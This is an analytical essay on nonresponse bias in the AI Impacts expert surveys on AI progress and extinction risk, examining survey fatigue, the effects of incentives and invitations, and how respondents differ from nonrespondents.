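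Survey fatigue may also have reduced response rates. The last three ESPAI waves came in consecutive years, and other teams contacted many of the same people. In a forum discussion of the 2022 wave, *2022 ai expert survey results*, a member of Zhang's team said that their 2019 survey had gone back to people who answered in 2016. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a random 60% of the 165,226 authors they had identified from a collection of preprints. Any researcher on ESPAI's contact list with a preprint in that collection had a better than even chance of receiving three emails about a different AI survey a few months before the December wave.

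The pattern of decline is consistent with survey fatigue. In 2023 the survey expanded to six venues, which AI Impacts notes brought in many people who had never received it, and the response rate fell only slightly. In 2024 the organisers returned to the same six venues, where many authors publish every year, and the rate dropped sharply. A worse contact list or a badly chosen month could also have caused that drop. AI Impacts has both years' lists and could test these explanations by comparing the 2024 response rates of people who were and were not invited in 2023. If fatigue caused the drop, those not invited in 2023 should have responded at close to the 2023 rate.

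Survey fatigue is a bigger threat to the results than spam filters or wrong addresses, because researchers who found the survey worthwhile the first time are the most likely to take it again.

### Whether 10% or 15% is unusually low

AI Impacts responds to criticism that its response rates are low by citing an analysis by Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys. Surveys with larger invitation lists had lower response rates, and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%. Specialised groups such as scientists also tended to respond less often. By this standard, the response rate was good in the 2023 wave and about as expected in the 2024 wave.

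Hamilton's report is a weak benchmark. It came from the maker of an online survey tool, so its 199 surveys are not a random sample of all surveys, and probably few of them went to lists as long as the ESPAI's. It is also more than twenty years old. People then received far less email and far fewer survey requests, which if anything makes the ESPAI's recent rates look more respectable. But the ESPAI compares well with Hamilton's figures only because the benchmark allows for lower rates on long lists. The 2016 and 2022 waves, which went to 1,634 and about 4,270 people, fell short of the 26% median, though part of that shortfall may reflect the specialised population. AI Impacts says that clear evidence on typical response rates is hard to find.

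Surveys of other scientists are a closer comparison. For *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors of climate papers to ask them to rate their own work, and about 14% replied. For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Doran and Zimmerman sent 10,257 earth scientists a questionnaire designed to take less than two minutes, and 31% answered. These figures, along with the 8% Bao and colleagues got, suggest that the 2023 ESPAI's 15% was normal for a mass email to authors and fairly good for a 15-minute questionnaire.

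Surveys of scientists can achieve much higher response rates than is normal for mass email. For *Religion among Academic Scientists* (2007), Ecklund and Scheitle randomly selected 2,198 researchers at leading American universities, enclosed $15 in cash with the first letter, and followed up by telephone. Three quarters took part, even though religion is at least as likely as AI risk to attract some people and put off others.

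No organiser could pursue 20,000 people in that way, but a random sample would be enough to describe them. If AI Impacts drew 1,000 names at random from its list and persuaded 75% of them to answer, it would have 750 respondents instead of 2,778. The margin of error would roughly double, from just under two points to about three and a half, but the gap between the worst-case bounds would shrink from 85 points to 25.

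## How the invitation and interest in AI risk affect who answers

People answer or ignore the same email for different reasons. One researcher answers because she likes thinking about the future of AI, and another because he wants the $50. A third deletes the message because she recognises an organiser's name and dislikes his conclusions. The wording of the invitation can influence some of these reasons, including those connected with people's opinions.

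Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed a general account of such decisions in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000). A request to take a survey has several features, such as its topic, sponsor, length and payment. Leverage is how strongly a feature pulls a particular person towards answering or pushes that person away. Salience is how prominent the feature is in the request. One way to write the idea is:

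inclination to answer = sum over all features of (leverage × salience)

A feature that nobody mentions to the invited person has a salience of zero, so it can't affect the decision, however strongly that person would feel about it. (Topic salience, which belongs to the person and not to the request, is closer to what the theory calls leverage.)

Suppose an organiser emails a survey invitation to a researcher who worries about human extinction from AI and a colleague who finds that worry foolish. If the invitation mentions extinction, the topic attracts the worried researcher and repels the sceptic. If it mentions only the future of AI, the topic has a weaker effect on both. A prominent offer of $50 probably attracts both, which makes the topic matter less to who answers.

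Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko tested how a survey's topic affects participation in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They took lists of people with an obvious reason to care about one subject, including teachers, new parents, older people and political donors. Telephone interviewers offered them surveys on randomly assigned topics, so some teachers were offered a survey about schools and others a survey about something else. The odds of cooperating were about 40% higher when the topic matched the group.

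For a group with a 15% response rate, 40% higher odds of answering would mean a rate of about 20%. If authors who would give 10% or more on the ESPAI's general extinction question had 40% higher odds of answering in 2023 than other authors, the published share of 47% would fall to about 40% among everyone invited. That is slightly more bias than in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.05.

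The real effect could be smaller, because people who are interested in AI risk don't necessarily think the risk is high. Some sceptics follow the debate closely and would be glad to give their opinion. The effect could also be larger, because belonging to a list is a crude sign of interest. Many teachers don't want to discuss schools, for example, so the experiment probably understates how much a topic affects response among people who really care about it. *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (Groves, Presser and others, 2006) reports further trials, which had mixed results.

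### What invited researchers could learn from the email

The ESPAI's organisers tried not to reveal that the survey covered risk. In 2023 they described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned neither risk nor extinction. But according to Grace and colleagues, the email included some of the organisers' names, their affiliations (the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts) and links to earlier surveys. They acknowledge that people who looked into these, or who already knew the survey, could find out more about the topic. They add that this was increasingly likely because many researchers had taken earlier waves and the results had attracted a lot of publicity.

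The links in the invitation were probably the least important clue that the survey asked about extinction. In 2023 they led to the abstract of the paper on the 2016 wave, which discusses dates but not extinction, and to a web page on the 2022 wave, which mentions extinction only some way down. AI Impacts doubts that many people learned of the extinction questions this way, and someone undecided about a 16-minute survey is unlikely to read a long results page first.

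The possible effect of the organisers' names on who responded is harder to dismiss. In the written comments of the 2024 wave, four respondents mentioned Katja Grace by name, and two of them said they were familiar with her. AI Impacts considers it unlikely that many people in a worldwide survey recognised the organisers. But the comments come only from people who took the survey, so they would not include a sceptic who recognised Grace's name and deleted the email.

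AI Impacts also points to the 2016 wave, when the project was almost unknown. The response rate was somewhat higher then, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2023. If the organisers' growing reputation had attracted many worried people, the median should have risen. This is useful evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one might not change the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. Recognition of the organisers could likewise have raised that share by ten points without changing the median.

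A comparison between regions gives some further reassurance. Grace and colleagues found that the median answer to the extinction questions was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. Recognition of the organisers can't easily explain this difference, because people who studied in the United States are more likely to have heard of a project based in Berkeley than people who studied in Asia. However, opinions may differ between regions for other reasons.

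AI Impacts reports that AI safety researchers often know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. Such encouragement can raise the response rate among safety researchers already on the list, but it can't bring in outsiders, as it could in an open survey, because each invited person receives a private link.

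Even readers who took the email at face value learned that the survey was about the future. Some machine learning researchers enjoy speculating about where the field is going, while others consider it a waste of time. The wording therefore reduces selection by interest in risk but leaves selection by interest in forecasting. If researchers who enjoy speculating expect faster progress than those who avoid it, this selection could affect the predicted dates more than the extinction figures.

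### The 2022 trial of logos and affiliations

In 2022, Grace sent invitations under several combinations of affiliations and logos, which gave her a chance to test the effect of the organisers' identity. The organisations named included Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute (then an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Some invitations had no logo or affiliation.

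AI Impacts reports that the combinations of logos all produced response rates of 8–9%. The wave reached about 17% only after several reminders. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone had an especially high rate, while Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute had an especially low one. Grace attributes the variation to chance.

She also warns that this "was not a careful scientific experiment". To raise the response rate, she sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and concentrated on the versions that seemed to be working. She thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had notably encouraged participation, but whether she would have depends on the size of the batches. If two batches of 200 emails had the same true response rate of 8.5%, chance could still produce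 a gap of five percentage points, so a logo that raised the rate from 8.5% to 12% might go unnoticed.

A larger trial would measure response rates more precisely, but even identical rates would not show that the same kinds of people had answered. A logo associated with AI risk could attract worried researchers and put off a similar number of sceptics. The table shows this for the earlier invented list of 10,000 researchers, in which 2,000 worried people would put the risk at 40% and the other 8,000 at 5%.

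| Logo on the invitation | Worried who answer | Others who answer | Response rate | Respondents' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 170 | 680 | 8.5% | 12% |
| Associated with AI risk | 290 | 560 | 8.5% | 16.9% |

The survey gets 850 answers with either logo, but the second logo raises the mean by about five points. The organisers would have to compare the answers themselves, as well as the number of answers, under each logo to detect this change.

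That test would take little extra work. If AI Impacts had put its own name on a random half of its 2023 invitations, each half would have produced about 1,390 respondents at the usual response rate. Nearly all of them would have answered the question about the long-run impact of HLMI. A difference of about four percentage points in the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% would have been large enough to distinguish from chance. A null result would apply only to the name on the invitation, since people could still recognise the survey from its questions or from news coverage.

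### Respondents who had barely thought about the subject

The strongest evidence that people deeply interested in AI risk don't account for the results comes from a survey question. The organisers asked all respondents how much thought they had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines", and offered five answers, each with a short example.

Both AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues emphasise that only 10.3% of respondents chose the highest option, "a great deal", which the survey illustrated as having a particular interest in the subject. Adding those who chose "a lot", meaning that they had thought enough to have their own views, brings the total to 1,113 people, or about 40% of respondents. A large minority had therefore considered the subject seriously, although most respondents were not specialists in it.

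The table groups the five options as Grace and colleagues do. The middle count is approximate because it comes from subtracting the other two groups from the 2,704 people who answered the question about HLMI's impact.

| Prior thought | What it meant | Respondents | Median on the extinction questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very little" or "a little" | At most a few conversations | 621 | 5% |
| "A moderate amount" | Occasional reading | about 970 | |
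| "A lot" or "a great deal" | Own views or a particular interest | 1,113 | 9% |

The 621 respondents who had hardly thought about the subject had a median of 5%, the same as respondents as a whole. AI Impacts argues that someone who has barely considered an issue is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. Such people are also less likely to have recognised the organisers. If people devoted to reducing AI risk had raised the overall median, the median among these 621 should have been lower.

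The same conclusion holds under a much harsher assumption about the most committed group. On the question about the impact of HLMI, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If everyone who had thought "a great deal" about the subject were among them, and all of those people were removed from the data, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. Removing the whole group goes further than any reasonable correction, since some of the invited researchers really do have a particular interest in the subject.

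The 10.3% is weaker evidence about whether selection took place at all. Grace and colleagues infer from it that the future of AI was not an ideological issue for a large proportion of respondents. That inference is reasonable, but nobody knows how common such an interest is among the authors they invited. If only 3% had it, about half of them must have answered, compared with 14% of the rest. The committed group would then be heavily overrepresented but still too small to determine the median.

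People who had thought more about the subject gave higher probabilities on the extinction questions, with a median of 9% compared with 5%. Grace and colleagues point out that the reason is unclear. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Either way, if interest makes researchers more likely to answer, the published probabilities are probably somewhat too high.

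The size of this difference is uncertain. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of those who had thought more put the probability of an extremely bad outcome of HLMI above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% can't be right if the same group's median answer was 5%, as the paper reports elsewhere. It also fits badly with the overall figure of 38% of respondents who gave 10% or more, because almost nobody in the middle group could then have done so. The gap between 9% and 5% on the extinction questions is therefore the safer comparison. Those who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15%, compared with 10% among those who had thought less), so interest didn't go only with pessimism.

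If selection depended only on how much people had thought about the subject, correcting for it would probably not bring the extinction median below 5%. The median of a combined group always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts, so it could fall below 5% only if people with "a moderate amount" of prior thought had a lower median than both other groups, which would be odd.

Selection could also occur among people who had thought equally little about the subject. Of two people who have each had two conversations about superhuman machines, one who found the idea alarming may be more willing to answer than one who found it silly. Both would choose "a little", and if so, the 621 respondents would include too many who were alarmed. Comparing them with more engaged respondents can't reveal this, because those who answered had thought no more about the subject than those who didn't.

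Refusal by sceptics creates the same difficulty. Researchers who consider talk of extinction unscientific and ignore the email, or open the survey and leave, are missing from the data however long they have thought about the subject, and excluding enthusiasts doesn't correct for their absence.

The result is also stronger evidence for a median of at least 5% than for the 10% reported for the 2024 wave. Only 51% of respondents in that wave gave 10% or more, so removing slightly more than 2% of all respondents, all from that group, would bring the median for the three versions combined below 10%.

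### An audience that chose the subject

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers to the same kind of question from people who openly selected themselves by interest in AI risk. They had come to an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Nate Soares, a co-author of the book and the president of MIRI. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

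Before the talk, the median answer of these 89 people was in the 40% to 60% band, and 57% of them put the risk at 40% or higher. The median on the ESPAI question from which Kestin and Soares adapted theirs was 5% in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of this gap but not all of it. The Harvard audience was mostly non-academics and answered more than two years later, after considerable progress in AI. They also chose from seven bands instead of writing a number. The organisers asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

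Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% of the audience agreed before the talk. In earlier surveys they cite, 70% of American voters and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with an identically worded statement. The undergraduates answered in 2024, and very few of the audience were undergraduates, so this isn't a clean comparison either. Still, a gap of more than 50 points within one university suggests that people who attend an event about AI risk can differ greatly from those around them.

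The ESPAI's respondents don't resemble the Harvard audience. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 wave, only one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of 25% or more. If interest in extinction had determined who answered as strongly as it did at Harvard, the survey would probably have received far more high estimates. A weaker effect of the same kind could still have influenced the survey without being so obvious.

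The Harvard results also show a weakness in the comparison by prior thought. Kestin and Soares asked attendees how much they had previously heard or read about arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and found no significant correlation between the answers and people's estimates before the talk. An analyst who looked only at the newcomers, as AI Impacts looked at respondents who had thought little about the subject, would have found an estimate similar to that of the other attendees and might have concluded that selection had no effect. Yet the whole audience, including the newcomers, had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. The two least familiar groups had only 16 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference, but even in a larger sample, similar estimates would not rule out a selection effect.

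The two cases differ in how much people knew when they decided to take part. The title of the Harvard event could attract someone who was worried but had read almost nothing about AI risk, while the ESPAI's email gave such a person much less to react to. The low estimates of prior thought among some ESPAI respondents are therefore reassuring only to the extent that the invitation concealed the subject. Concealing it was easier in 2016 than in 2024, after three waves of publicity about researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction.

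## What payment does to the response rate and to who answers

AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitations, so that interest in the subject would have less influence on who took part. It paid respondents for the same reason, since a researcher with no interest in the future of AI may still answer for $50.

Payment raises the number of answers, an effect organisers can measure by offering money to only some of the people they invite. It also changes the mix of people who answer, because money appeals to some people more than to others. More answers make a survey more precise, but only a change in who answers can reduce nonresponse bias, and that change can also increase it.

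The table uses the earlier invented list of 10,000 researchers, in which 2,000 worried people would put the risk of extinction at 40% and the other 8,000 would put it at 5%, so the true mean is 12%. Payment doubles the response rate in every row except the first.

| Effect of payment | Worried who answer | Others who answer | Response rate | Respondents' mean | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
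| No payment | 11.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 3.7 |
| Doubles everyone's willingness | 23% | 13% | 15% | 15.7% | 3.7 |
| Adds 7.5 points in both groups | 19% | 14% | 15% | 13.9% | 1.9 |
| Attracts mainly the worried | 31% | 11% | 15% | 19.5% | 7.5 |

Organisers who looked only at the response rate could not tell the last three rows apart. The case for paying respondents depends on something like the third row, where money brings in an equal share of each group, so the people who came for the topic make up a smaller share of respondents. The last row could occur if, for example, most of the worried researchers were students with little money.

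Grace and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Marinescu and others to support their use of payment. That paper concluded that incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews. Reviewing an employer is quite different from answering a survey about the future of AI, and an experiment in Norway, described below, found that larger incentives made bias worse.

### What experiments on payment have found

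*The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (2013), by Eleanor Singer and Cong Ye, reviewed the research on paying people to answer surveys. Cash raised response rates more than gifts did, and payment in advance worked better than a promise of payment or a lottery. Larger sums brought in more people, but with diminishing returns. There was much less research on whether incentives reduce nonresponse bias.

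A common explanation for why paying in advance works better is that people who have already received money feel they owe something in return. They also don't have to trust the sender to pay them later. The ESPAI's $50 was only promised, in an email from an organisation that many recipients had never heard of.

Promised payments usually have modest effects. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis by Mercer and others in which a promise of $10 raised participation by around 5%. In two other studies it cites, $10 raised participation by 5.4 percentage points and $20 by 8.4 points.

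Dutz and colleagues' own data come from a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults and randomly assigned them different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed the survey. Dutz and colleagues analysed the 92% of the sample whom the agency had asked to answer online.

| Chance of winning the card | Share who took part |
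|---|---|
| None | 45.7% |
| 1% or 5% | about 47.5% |
| 7% or 10% | about 51.6% |

Raising the chance of winning the lottery from 1% to 5%, or from 7% to 10%, barely changed the response rate. The rate seems to have changed in rough steps rather than in proportion to the lottery's value, so paying more doesn't always bring in more people, even in a well-run experiment.

Payment also raises response rates among well-paid professionals. A 2007 review by VanGeest, Johnson and Welch found that even small cash payments did so in surveys of physicians. There is less evidence about academics. Ecklund and Scheitle's survey of American scientists combined cash with telephone follow-up, so it's unclear how much the cash contributed to its high response rate.

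### The ESPAI's payments and trials

According to AI Impacts, the reward in 2023 depended on the respondent's country, which a payment service inferred from their IP address. The service could offer a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard or a donation to one of 15 charities. If all 2,778 respondents had claimed the full amount, payments would have totaled about $139,000. Grace mentions round figures of $100,000 and 2,000 people paid.

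Grace and colleagues report that the paid group in the 2023 pilot trial of payment had "substantially higher response rates" but give no figure for either group. Each group had about 1,000 addresses, so the trial could detect a fairly small effect. If 8% of the unpaid group had answered, a gap of about 2.5 percentage points would have been statistically significant.

The trial also probably lasted only about four days. The organisers invited the pilot groups on 11 October, reminded them on 13 October, and invited everyone else on 15 October. They then offered payment to the unpaid group too, which ended the comparison. Some people who answered quickly for $50 might have answered for nothing after a third or fourth reminder. The trial is therefore good evidence that payment increased early responses, but not of how much it added to the final rate of 15%.

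The evidence on larger payments is weaker. In an online discussion of the 2023 results, a critic suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering them more, perhaps $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". She probably meant the 2022 wave, since the 2023 trial only compared $50 with no payment. She didn't say how many people she had offered $100, what she had offered the others or whether she had assigned the amounts at random.

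If the trial belonged to the 2022 wave, it may have had the same weaknesses as Grace's informal test of logos that year. If she had offered $100 to 200 people and a smaller sum to another 200, and the true response rates were 17% and 15%, the $100 group would have had the lower rate more than a quarter of the time by chance. A larger offer could also actually put people off, because an email from a stranger promising $100 looks even more like a fraud than one promising $50. Her remark is a reason to doubt that $100 would have raised the response rate much, but it is not evidence that $100 lowers it.

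The ESPAI's past waves don't show how payment affects the response rate either. AI Impacts says it has experimented over the years with how much to pay respondents, but its FAQ doesn't list the amounts for 2016, 2022 and 2024. A change in payment could have contributed to the fall in response rates between waves.

### Incentives in other surveys of researchers

The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers offered payment by lottery. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), one respondent in ten would receive a $250 gift card for a questionnaire that took a median of 17.4 minutes. The average payment was therefore $25 per respondent, half of what AI Impacts offered in 2023. The paper reports a response rate of 17%, or 524 of 3,030 people contacted. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 20% because it counts fewer people as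 contacted.

| Survey | Incentive | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | One-in-ten chance of $250 | 17% or 20% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | $50 promised | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | None | 4% by AI Impacts' count, 7.6% counting everyone who started |
| Ecklund and Scheitle, American scientists | $15 cash with the first letter | 75% |

These rates don't rise with the amount offered. The smallest payment in the table had by far the highest response rate, and the lottery did at least as well as a guaranteed $50. However, the surveys also differed in year, topic, contact list and number of reminders, so the table doesn't show that lotteries work better on AI researchers. Comparing the ESPAI with O'Donovan and colleagues, one of which paid while the other didn't, has the same problem. Only the 2023 pilot compared paid and unpaid AI researchers in the same week with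 the same questionnaire.

### Who is moved by $50

In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023), professors at major American research universities reported earning an average of about $153,000 a year and working about 49 hours a week. That is around $60 an hour, so the $50 offer was roughly three times the $16 that 16 minutes of such a professor's time is worth.

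The table extends the calculation to two invented salaries, assuming the same working hours.

| Researcher | Earnings per hour | Working time that $50 pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student on $40,000 a year | about $16 | about 3 hours |
| Average professor in the survey | about $60 | 50 minutes |
| Industry researcher on $500,000 a year | about $196 | 15 minutes |

By this measure, $50 was a generous offer to almost everyone in academia. It covered the time the survey took for anyone earning up to about $480,000 a year, and some researchers at the leading AI companies earn more than that. But people don't weigh every email this way. A professor who has the time may not want to bother claiming a gift card, and a well-paid researcher may like the idea of sending $50 to a charity.

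Payment plausibly attracts students more than senior or industry researchers, but nobody has published a test of this. AI Impacts found that respondents in 2023 were less likely than nonrespondents to work in industry or to be highly cited. This could be because $50 matters less to well-paid people, or because senior people get more email. The 2023 pilot could help separate the two explanations. If payment was responsible, the paid group should have contained a larger share of students and junior academics than the unpaid group did before it received the same offer.

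Payment could be more or less effective in poorer countries. Fifty dollars buys more there, which should make the offer more attractive. But Grace and colleagues note that the payment service did not allow some participants to receive rewards, and their invitation warned that in some countries only charitable donations would be available. They don't say how many people this affected. Such differences could matter for the results, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median on the extinction questions than those who took it in Europe or North America. The published probabilities would be higher if payment brought in many extra people in Asia, and lower if researchers there often didn't respond because they couldn't collect the money.

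### Random payments as a test for bias

Payment can also help to detect nonresponse bias if organisers assign the amounts at random, because randomly chosen groups start with the same mix of opinions. If a larger payment brings more answers from one group, and those answers differ on average from the other group's, then willingness to respond must be related to opinion, and at least one group's result is biased.

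This reasoning assumes that payments change response rates "without affecting the responses themselves", a condition that *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) states for such methods in general. If $50 made people more careful, or more eager to please the organisers, their answers could change even if the same people responded.

With one more assumption, that payment puts nobody off, organisers can also work out what the extra people think. Write r₀ and m₀ for the response rate and mean answer in the group offered less, and r₁ and m₁ for those in the group offered more. The people who answered only because of the larger payment then have a mean of:

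mean of the people added = (r₁ × m₁ − r₀ × m₀) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)

In the third row of the invented example, the response rate rises from 7.5% to 15% while the mean falls from 15.7% to 13.9%. The formula gives the added people a mean of about 12%, well below that of the people who answered without payment. Organisers who saw this would know that the unpaid result was unrepresentative.

In the second row, payment doubles everyone's willingness to respond, so the mean stays at 15.7%. The test fails to detect the bias because the organisers see no difference between the groups, although both results are 3.7 points too high. A difference between payment groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a survey can be biased without one.

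Dutz and colleagues could check the test in the Norwegian survey because the statistics agency could link everyone it had invited, including people who didn't answer, to official records of earnings and employment. Those records showed large differences between participants and nonparticipants. Using only the survey answers, the researchers then compared people who had been offered different chances of winning the card. The answers differed significantly between these groups, so the test would have detected the bias even without the records.

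Dutz and colleagues also found little sign that the incentive itself altered people's answers. Participants' reports of whether they had applied for unemployment benefits matched official records 98% of the time, and accuracy hardly varied with the incentive. This is reassuring for questions of fact, but the assumption that payment doesn't alter answers is harder to defend for the ESPAI, because nobody can check a stated probability of human extinction against a record.

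In Norway, the people who took part only because of a higher incentive differed from nonparticipants even more than the other participants did, so a larger incentive raised both the response rate and the bias. Adjusting the result toward the people who needed more money to answer, on the assumption that they were closer to those who never answer, would have made the result less accurate.

Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of nonparticipants. Some saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it. A higher incentive can persuade the first kind but not the second. In Norway, the two kinds differed from participants in opposite directions, and incentives changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction from reminders.

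Among the 15,189 AI researchers who had a working address but never opened the 2023 questionnaire, some had presumably read the offer of $50 and declined it, and others had never seen it. If those who declined were mostly sceptics and those who missed it were mostly busy senior researchers, a larger payment would add mostly sceptics, and their answers would be weak evidence of what the senior researchers think.

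AI Impacts already has the data for a small version of the test, because its 2023 pilot assigned payment at random. Grace and colleagues compare how many people in the pilot answered but not what they said. A comparison of the answers would be worth publishing, although it could reveal only a very large difference. Suppose 150 people in the paid group answered, and 100 in the unpaid group answered before they were offered payment. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% would have to differ between the groups by about 12 percentage points to rule out chance. Dutz and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier study that randomized payments and reported little sign of selection. For all but one of the variables they checked, the study had too few people to detect differences that mattered.

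In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace suggests a larger test: paying some respondents "much more than $50" and estimating the effect. Suppose the organisers offered $50 to a random half of 20,000 researchers and $200 to the other half, and that 10% and 15% answered. They could detect a gap of about four percentage points between the two groups in the share of respondents who give a probability of 10% or more on an extinction question. Only a third of the better-paid respondents would have answered because of the extra money, so that third would have to differ from the other two thirds by about 12 points to produce such a gap. The payments would cost $350,000, about two and a half times the most that AI Impacts can have paid respondents in 2023.

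A cheaper version would offer $50 to a random half of the researchers and nothing to the rest. If 10% of those offered payment and 6% of the others answered, the test would be nearly as sensitive and the payments would total $50,000, half as much as paying everyone. The survey would lose about 400 answers, which would slightly widen its margin of error. But this version would test only the people whom $50 can persuade, and the 2023 wave already included them. Only a much larger payment could bring in researchers who had turned down $50.

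## How respondents differ from nonrespondents in citations, seniority and background

Organisers can use public information to learn about researchers who turned down the $50 or never saw the offer. Everyone on the invitation list has published a paper, and many have a university web page, a LinkedIn profile or an entry on Google Scholar, which counts citations. The organisers can look up the same facts about respondents and a random sample of nonrespondents, then compare the two groups. This can show whether the survey overrepresents some kinds of researchers, such as younger ones or those outside industry.

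Looking up a few hundred nonrespondents is enough to compare them with respondents. For the 2023 wave, the organisers checked 589 of the 15,681 people who had a working address but didn't respond. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a percentage is at most about four points.

### The 2016 comparison

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compares 406 respondents to the first ESPAI with 399 randomly chosen nonrespondents. It measures seniority as years since starting a PhD. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

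| Public fact | Respondents | Nonrespondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of citations | 2,740 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| Gender not found | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.048 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |
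| Region of first degree not found | 8.4% | 12.5% | 0.07 |

Grace and colleagues also averaged the logarithms of the citation counts, which gives the most-cited researchers much less influence. Those averages correspond to about 365 citations for a typical respondent and 600 for a typical nonrespondent. The ratio is much the same as for the means, so a few famous nonrespondents don't account for the gap in mean citations by themselves.

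Combined with the overall response rate of 21%, the figures imply that about 23% of the men answered but only about 13% of the women. The difference looks smaller when comparing the percentage of women among respondents and nonrespondents, because the field has so few women.

Nonrespondents had on average 65% more citations and nearly 30% more years in the field than respondents. Grace and colleagues describe the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin as small, which is fair for country of origin but not for citations or seniority. These gaps matter only if senior and junior researchers disagree about the future of AI.

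The comparison has 406 respondents, although the usual figure for the 2016 wave is 352. The paper gives both numbers without explaining the difference. Most likely, the 406 include about 50 people who started the questionnaire but answered too little of it to count. The number of forecasts fits this explanation. In 2016, respondents were asked about either HLMI or the full automation of labour, and Grace and colleagues report 259 and 97 responses to those questions, or 356 in total.

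If so, the comparison slightly understates how much the 352 differed from the nonrespondents. For example, if the extra 54 people had spent as long in the field as the nonrespondents, the remaining 352 would have averaged 8.2 years, not 8.6.

### The 2019 and 2023 comparisons

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2019 survey. They used a multiple regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to responding while holding the others constant. Respondents had a lower h-index than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in academia. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents, a much smaller gap than in 2016. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the level of response bias was not concerning.

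For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The next table gives their results for four groups, along with the implied response rates at an overall rate of 15%.

| Group in 2023 | Published ratio | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working in industry | 61% | 9–10% |
| Women | 66% | about 10% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | about 10% |
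| People in Asia | 84% | about 13% |

The meaning of the first two ratios changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond "as the base rate", meaning the rate for everyone invited. In the journal version, they wrote that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and they changed the sentence about women in the same way. The two readings give response rates only about half a percentage point apart.

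The figure for Asia is ambiguous in a different way. Both versions of the paper refer to "people in Asia", while AI Impacts applies the same 84% to people who took their first degree there. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California belongs only to the second group. This matters because the published regional differences of opinion are based on where respondents took their first degree.

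People in industry were roughly 40% less likely to respond than the average person on the list, so the paper's abstract somewhat overstates the case when it says that most groups responded at similar rates. The list also leaves out company researchers who don't publish, which further reduces industry's representation.

Respondents were less cited than nonrespondents in all three surveys, and less likely to work in industry in the two that report a comparison. Only the 2016 survey provides direct evidence that respondents were earlier in their careers, although citations and the h-index, which build up with age, provide indirect evidence. The 2023 organisers compared the years in which people had started their PhDs, but their account of participation does not report the result.

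### Missing records and repeated tests

In 2016, nonrespondents were more likely than respondents to have little information about them online. The organisers couldn't determine the gender of 5.8% of nonrespondents, compared with 2.7% of respondents. If all the respondents of unknown gender were women and all such nonrespondents were men, women would have made up 8.1% of respondents and 10.0% of nonrespondents, a gap that chance could easily produce. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much missing information about a few people can affect a comparison of small groups.

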